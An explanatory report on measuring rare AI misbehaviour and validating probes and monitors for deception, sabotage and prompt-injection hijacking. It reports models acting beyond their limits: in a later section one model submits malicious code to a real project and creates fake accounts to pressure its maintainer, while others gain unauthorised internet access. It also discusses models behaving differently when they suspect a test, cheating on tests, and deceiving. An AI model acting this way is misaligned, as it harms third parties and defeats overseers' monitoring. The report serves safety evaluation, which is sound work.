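P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(event given the last level).

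If an event requires eight steps, and each has a 1 in 10 chance given that the earlier steps have happened, the event has a probability of 1 in 100 million. An evaluator can estimate each step's chance from about a thousand cases, but she would have to sample about 300 million random prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

Text is hard to change gradually from one level to the next, so Parulekar and Liu searched the model's internal activations instead. They first fitted a probability distribution to the activations that random prompts produce. The estimates are only as accurate as that fit, and they traced some severe underestimates to it. Some of the activations the method finds may also not correspond to any possible prompt.

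Parulekar and Liu tested the method on models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would follow prompts made of independently chosen tokens. The method was usually less biased than the best existing one, which tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities, but its errors varied more from token to token. An evaluator who mainly fears underestimating a danger might therefore prefer the older method. They described their estimates as diagnostic evidence and not as a safety certification.

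Both splitting methods work best with access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes RARETRAP, a related method for models whose internals are hidden. It also uses intermediate events of increasing severity.

### When the judge is wrong

Each of these methods needs a way to decide whether a response counts as harmful. Evaluators cannot read millions of responses, so they usually rely on another classifier, called a *judge*. When harmful responses are rare enough, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them.

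Suppose a model responds harmfully once in a million attempts, and the judge flags every harmful response but also 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. Among 10 million responses, the judge will flag the ten harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the measured rate will be about 101 times the true rate. Sampling more responses would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this overestimate.

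As with any labeller, subtracting the judge's false-positive rate helps only if the evaluator knows that rate extremely accurately. If she believes it is 1.05 in 10,000 when it is actually 1 in 10,000, the corrected rate will be negative.

To keep false events to a tenth of the real ones, a better judge would need a false-positive rate of no more than 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes 30 million harmless responses with no false alarms. Measuring the judge's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 harmful responses, which the model would produce in about 62 million attempts. The judge is itself a classifier for an extremely rare target, so the evaluator needs scarce positives to validate it too.

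Importance sampling doesn't remove the problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's responses, whether or not the judge is right. It can also magnify the effect of a single mistake. If the original model is 20 times as likely as the altered one to write a certain harmless response, that response has a weight of 20. Wrongly flagging it once in a sample of 1,000 would add 2 percentage points to the estimate, which is 20,000 times the true rate of 1 in a million.

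An altered model provides plenty of harmful responses for testing the judge's sensitivity, but these synthetic positives may be more blatant than the harmful responses the original model occasionally writes. Weighting can correct for this only if the altered model also writes subtle harmful responses.

Experts can recheck whatever the judge flags. In the example, they would read about 1,010 responses and confirm ten, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in a million. But they would still not know how many harmful responses the judge had missed. Angell and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways that a judge would not detect.

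The judge's errors may also have affected the finding that repeated sampling eventually draws harmful responses to many requests. With 10,000 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one for 63% of requests. The Olmo-3-7B result suggests a lower error rate, since only 17.9% of requests to that model had any flagged response. If false alarms were spread evenly across requests, the judge's false-positive rate on that model was at most about 2 in 100,000. The rate could have been higher for Llama-3.1-8B, whose responses may have been harder to classify.

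Yang and colleagues avoided the problem in most of their tests by choosing events that can be identified without judgement. As a result, the estimates checked at probabilities near 1 in a billion are for the appearance of ordinary tokens, while estimates of actual harm have been reliably checked only down to about 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues used keywords as a compromise in some tests, but a warning or a refusal can contain the same keyword as a dangerous answer.

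### Test prompts and real use

Even with a perfect judge, an estimate applies only to the kinds of prompt that the evaluator used. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts the model receives in use. They suggested using records of past use or a small trial release to bring the two closer, but did not study how accurate the forecasts remain when the prompts change. Angell and colleagues similarly proposed building a model of ordinary users' prompts. Their tests covered single prompts to models that answer without first reasoning at length. For a conversation or an agent that uses software tools, the evaluator would also have to simulate how people and tools respond at each step.

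A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. Suppose a model deletes a company's files in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks but never does so when the files look artificial. An evaluator who uses artificial files would get an estimate of zero, even with a perfect method. Extra samples and better weights would not correct this, because all the methods measure how the model responds to the prompts it receives, including any clues that the situation is a test.

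Replaying prompts recorded from real use removes many of those clues. This is fairly simple for a single question, since the model receives exactly the text that a user sent. It is harder for an agent, because the evaluator has to replace real bank accounts or email servers with imitations, which the model may detect.

Jones and colleagues suggested that developers also keep measuring after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability among users' prompts. If that probability rises towards a dangerous level, developers can forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk and may be able to act before the first harmful response.

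## Validating detectors of rare AI misbehaviour

Developers use detectors to identify which of a model's responses are harmful, since knowing how often it misbehaves is not enough to find them. Some detectors are probes, which read the model's internal activations. Others are *monitors*, usually a second language model that reads what the first one wrote and did. An evaluator needs examples of misbehaviour to validate either kind, so she first has to decide what counts as a positive.

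Some misbehaviour is clear from the act alone. An agent that deletes a company's files without permission is a positive, whatever the reason. Deception is harder to label because the label depends on what the model was trying to do. Smith and colleagues focused on *strategic deception*, in which an AI system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. They identified three problems that make the existing examples doubtful.

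### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

A model's misleading answer may be a learned reflex rather than an attempt to influence what the user believes. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model that researchers trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably closer to the dog. To tell the difference, an evaluator has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes too, for example by checking whether the dog still whines when its owner is obviously sceptical.

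Role-play can also be mislabelled as deception. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe after a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if writing a story, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK counts the reply as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt, but an actor who speaks false lines is not trying to fool the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, but it rarely did so for prompts from real applications.

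A prompt can also change what the model believes. Researchers often ask a neutral question first, then add pressure and count a contradictory answer as a lie. This assumes that the new prompt didn't change the model's belief. After MASK prompts, Gemini nearly always identified itself correctly once told to stop role-playing. But when the prompt told it that it was Qwen, a rival model, researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its answers were honest.

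They count a model as believing something to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. People can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation its only actions are the words it produces.

Unreliable labels can make a poor detector look good. Suppose a test set contains 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, of which 70 are really role-play and 30 are strategic deception. A detector that flags 65 of the role-play transcripts and 3 of the strategic deception transcripts has a measured sensitivity of 68%, but its sensitivity to strategic deception is 10%. Collecting more transcripts labelled in the same way would not reveal the problem.

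### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds, and judged each one useful but insufficient alone.

An evaluator could look for any statement the model believes is false, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception. But the evaluator still has to establish what the model believes, since a false statement may be a mistake, and decide whether fiction counts as falsehood.

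She could instead take labels from the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes that it intends to deceive the user, the label is fairly clear. But every positive in the test would then contain a written plan, and any deception without one would count as a negative, so a detector that only recognises written plans would get a perfect score. Smith and colleagues thought this approach was sound for the models of 2025, but expected that more capable models might deceive without writing down their intentions.

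Studying behaviour "in the wild", such as a coding agent cheating on its tests, provides more evidence because the agent's actions may contradict its claims. It also introduces more explanations to rule out, such as the agent having learned a habit that earned rewards in training, without any plan to mislead. Smith and colleagues still considered this one of the more promising directions, partly because a developer can specify the harmful act and build a detector for it.

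### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can also train a model to misbehave and use its outputs as test positives. They call such a model a *model organism*, by analogy with laboratory mice. It can supply thousands of examples, and the evaluator knows what she trained it to do. Smith and colleagues initially hoped this would solve the labelling problem, but changed their minds.

Training shapes a model's behaviour directly, but its beliefs and goals only indirectly. One well-known model organism misbehaves only when a trigger phrase appears, and later work suggested that this was a conditioned reflex. A detector that catches this model may therefore be detecting the reflex rather than a belief or goal behind the misbehaviour.

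Another method is to train a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, in the hope that it will come to believe the claim and can then be trained to lie about it. This sometimes works, but less reliably when the claim is implausible. The evaluator still has to judge what the model believes from its answers and behaviour, as she did before training.

Models trained to lie tend to confess when asked whether they have just lied, so a very simple detector can do well on them. Further training can stop them confessing, but then the evaluator can no longer confirm the hidden belief by asking. Smith and colleagues suggested choosing beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model that has learned to believe the user is a woman may write differently to that user even if it never reveals the belief.

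Transcripts from one trained model are also closely related, so 1,000 transcripts from each of five model organisms amount to little more than five cases. If a detector recognises all five when each is held out in turn, it has at best caught five out of five independent positives, which gives a lower limit of 48% on its sensitivity to misbehaving models of that kind. The limit does not apply to models whose misbehaviour nobody intended.

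Model organisms, like other synthetic positives, are still useful for rejecting detectors, because a detector that misses crude, frequent lies is unlikely to catch rare, careful ones.

### The case for simple examples

The remaining workaround is to train the detector on simple deception and hope that it generalises. This is plausible because machine-learning methods often work beyond their training examples, and researchers can steer a language model's behaviour reasonably well with a single direction in its activations, derived from one pair of prompts. If a model's activations share some feature whenever it deceives, a probe that learns the feature from simple lies could also catch sophisticated ones.

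Smith and colleagues accept that this could happen but object that nobody can currently test whether it has. They expect simpler kinds of deception to rely on separate mechanisms, so a probe trained on one kind might not detect another. A developer also needs good evidence that a detector works before pausing a deployment because of its alarms, especially if the model's visible behaviour looks innocent.

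How much evidence a detector needs depends on how its alarms will be used. Reading one more transcript takes little effort, so a detector that might generalise could be worth running to select transcripts for review long before anyone can justify a shutdown based on its alarms. If reviewers confirmed some of those alarms, the confirmed cases would be the first real positives available for testing.

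Results on simpler targets are mixed. Checkervarty's probes transferred well between kinds of high-stakes conversation but poorly between kinds of instruction-following. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites an earlier deception probe that flagged conversations about deception even when the model's reply was honest. Researchers therefore have to test whether a detector generalises for each target.

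### Training a probe on one to ten positives

If a developer confirms a few real cases, she has to decide how to train on them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied this in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper. They took datasets with many labelled positives and trained probes on only a few of those positives.

One task was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9b as it read them, and the other was to recognise dishonest answers on MASK from the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. For each number of positives, the researchers compared a balanced training set with one with many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). They also tested the email probes on spam text messages. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed performance, averaged over the five kinds of probe with the highest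 AUROC.

| Test | AUROC, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate, 1–10 positives | Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | 0.000 | +9.3 points | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.007 | +3.4 points | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.011 | −3.1 points | −5.9 points |

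The gain with few positives is roughly as expected. Wang's variance formula for logistic regression implies that, when features have weak effects, the weights have about twice the variance with a balanced training set as with unlimited negatives. Adding negatives can therefore help at most about as much as doubling the positives. Extra negatives can also hurt, as they did with the text messages, where they lowered the probe's sensitivity to a kind of spam absent from its training data.

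Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives with this synthetic spam raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by 0.026 and their sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real positives. Increasing the positives 10-fold or 20-fold made most probes worse, particularly when there were very few real examples. They suspected that the probes had begun to learn the language model's style. Some of the synthetic emails were also very similar to one another.

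In an experiment with Qwen models of different sizes, probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, though the trend was uneven. This is encouraging for monitoring more capable models, but spam is easy for a modern language model to recognise, and an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour may be harder.

### What simulated scarcity validates

Tyagi and Heimersheim used fixed settings in their main experiments and held out no positives for tuning, which is realistic when positives are scarce. But they measured the results on balanced test sets with plenty of positives, which a developer with three confirmed cases would not have. They also picked the five best kinds of probe by AUROC, and used a layer of Gemma that an earlier study had already found to work well. In another experiment they tuned the probes by cross-validation, but did not count the positives used for tuning towards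 the total.

The data were also cleaner than a developer's would be, because the emails were limited to those Gemma classified correctly when asked, and the MASK questions to those Llama answered correctly without pressure. This filtering helps separate dishonesty from ignorance, but it leaves out confusing cases. The MASK labels also have the role-play problem described above.

These choices are reasonable in a study of training methods. Simulated scarcity can show that one method, such as using all the negatives, tends to produce better probes than another. Researchers can repeat the experiment with different sets of three positives and average the results, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did with ten random seeds, so that the comparison depends less on which positives were picked. A developer can then choose a method without using up any of her own positives.

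Testing a training recipe on spam does not validate a sabotage detector built with the same recipe. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on three confirmed transcripts of an agent sabotaging code, along with thousands of ordinary transcripts. The spam results give her no estimate of the probe's sensitivity to sabotage, because sabotage may be harder to recognise and her three transcripts may be an unlucky draw. If she holds out each transcript in turn and the probe catches all three, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still extends down to 29%, and even that assumes the transcripts are independent and representative.

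### Detectors of hijacked agents

Attacks on AI agents are easier to label than deception, and researchers have produced thousands of examples. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. A detector can check the records of an agent's tool use for signs that it was hijacked.

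*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven published evaluations of these and related detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases in the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test the detector on a second benchmark or source.

The paper also reports its own tests. One detector was a logistic regression that used the tools the agent called and features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. On AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, it had an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to flag 80% of the training positives, it caught 77% of the attacks in the test set and wrongly flagged 19% of the negatives. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each attack caught. At an attack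 rate of 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%.

Precision also depended on the negatives. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks.

| Negatives | Share wrongly flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Test mixture, 27% of them hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

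A developer can therefore change the reported precision threefold by changing the mixture of negatives, even if the detector, the attacks and the attack rate stay the same. Abbasi and colleagues recommended stating that mixture with every precision figure.

They also tested what happens when agents use unfamiliar tools. When every tool was known, a neural network that read the sequence of tool calls had an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.830 for a simple regression that ignored the tools' identities. When they hid all the tool names at test time, the network's AUROC fell to 0.674 and the regression's stayed the same. The regression became the better detector when somewhere between a quarter and half of the tool calls involved unknown tools. Hiding some names at random during training greatly reduced the drop in AUROC. A developer who chose the network for its result on familiar tools could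 therefore have picked the worse detector for a customer with new ones.

### A second benchmark

In their hardest test, Abbasi and colleagues applied detectors trained on AgentDrift to AgentDojo, which contains recorded sessions of agents working in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office applications. The AUROCs were 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. When they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo itself, the AUROCs were 0.741 to 0.996, so the task was learnable.

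The best detectors on each benchmark had apparently learned to recognise traces of how its data was produced. In AgentDrift, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and only 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, a rule that checked for five fixed phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. The benchmarks also differ in their tools, their attacks and their definition of a successful attack, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the failure.

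One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It is a prompt for a language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request, and it needs no training on either benchmark. With Llama 3.3, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, which supports the case that a detector can generalise if it judges the behaviour itself. However, Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may be optimistic. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would still be only 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision would be 32% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift.

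Kale and Vishwanath found similar shortcuts in probes for detecting injected instructions. In the standard test, the negatives come from other points in the same attacked conversations. A regression that used only position in the conversation and text lengths, not the words or the model's activations, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

The study therefore compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. It also tested harmless notices formatted like an attack. Across six models, in applications they had been trained on, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the harmless notices. A new probe, trained with such cases added as negatives, flagged 17% of the twins and 11% of the notices. With a threshold set on normal traffic, it still caught a median of 95% of the successful attacks. In new applications, false alarms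 stayed low, but the share of attacks caught varied considerably between models.

Matched negatives are useful when a developer has very few positives. She may not be able to find another real case of sabotage, but she can often construct the same session without the sabotage and check that the detector no longer fires.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded several natural positives during a cybersecurity challenge in which models had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the tests as deliberately permissive, with live internet access and some safety filters switched off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations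 in ten of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated. The transcript is clearly a positive example of an unauthorised attack. It could also be an example of either strategic deception or a model acting on a mistaken belief, a distinction of the kind Smith and colleagues considered very hard to make.

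In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident by replaying it. Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The team produced such a summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the outside world's responses, so the replays could do no harm. Separately, the team gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer.

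After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all sixteen additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

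The team listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often saw a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues called this a form of motivated reasoning. They acknowledged that much of their evidence came from the model's reasoning and answers, which they could not verify, and that they lacked details of its training.

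Researchers can thus use a single transcript to run controlled experiments on what influences the behaviour, compare several models and examine the label more closely. The transcript can also supply matched negatives, since the 22 samples in which Mythos 5 did not continue began from the same situation as the three in which it did. A good detector should tell the two groups apart.

The replays cannot supply many independent positives. They share one challenge, one maintainer and one history, so a detector that recognises any of these may flag every replay. If the detector's results on replays of the same incident have a correlation of 0.8, 25 replays provide about as much information as 1.2 independent incidents, and 1,000 replays provide hardly more. The replays also cannot show how often the model attacks in ordinary use, because each one begins just before an attack.

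### A hundred simulated scenarios

To see whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated system to create 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for each of the six other models.

These scenarios provide more varied test positives than the replays, but one system generated them all, and the models sometimes noticed that they were artificial. In 89% of samples, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. A detector trained or tested on those transcripts could rely on remarks about fakery that would be missing from a real attack.

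Models that recognise a test can also misbehave less during it, which leaves fewer positive examples. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion. A developer who collects positives from such tests may get very few from the models she most needs to monitor.

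### How developers test their own monitors

AI developers report how well their monitors perform on synthetic attacks, which are fabricated transcripts of an agent causing harm. However, AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the evaluators generated them. With 10,000 synthetic attacks, the usual margin of error would be less than 1 percentage point, so the way attacks are generated could change the measured miss rate far more than the sampling error that a developer would normally report.

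A natural positive can reveal a weakness in a detector that synthetic positives miss. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the monitor Anthropic ran on finished transcripts would probably not have flagged another incident involving Mythos 5, which occurred during Anthropic's own testing, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions appear justified. One likely miss provides little evidence about the monitor's overall sensitivity, but future tests should include positives of this kind.

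Anthropic has also checked a large search against known incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were meant to be offline. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

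Catching all four incidents gives a lower limit of 40% on sensitivity, if the incidents are independent. These four were not independent, since they all occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, and a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic also knew about all four before it designed the search, so they were not a held-out test set.

An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts of runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission only while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group. Testing the classifier on the transcripts already searched could not have revealed the miss, because the mistake was in choosing which transcripts to search.

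A random check of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage of the larger search set aside would provide very little evidence about missed incidents. If reviewers read 100,000 of them and found no incidents, up to about 14,000 could remain. To show with 95% confidence that no more than four remained, reviewers would have to read about 213 million transcripts and find no incidents.
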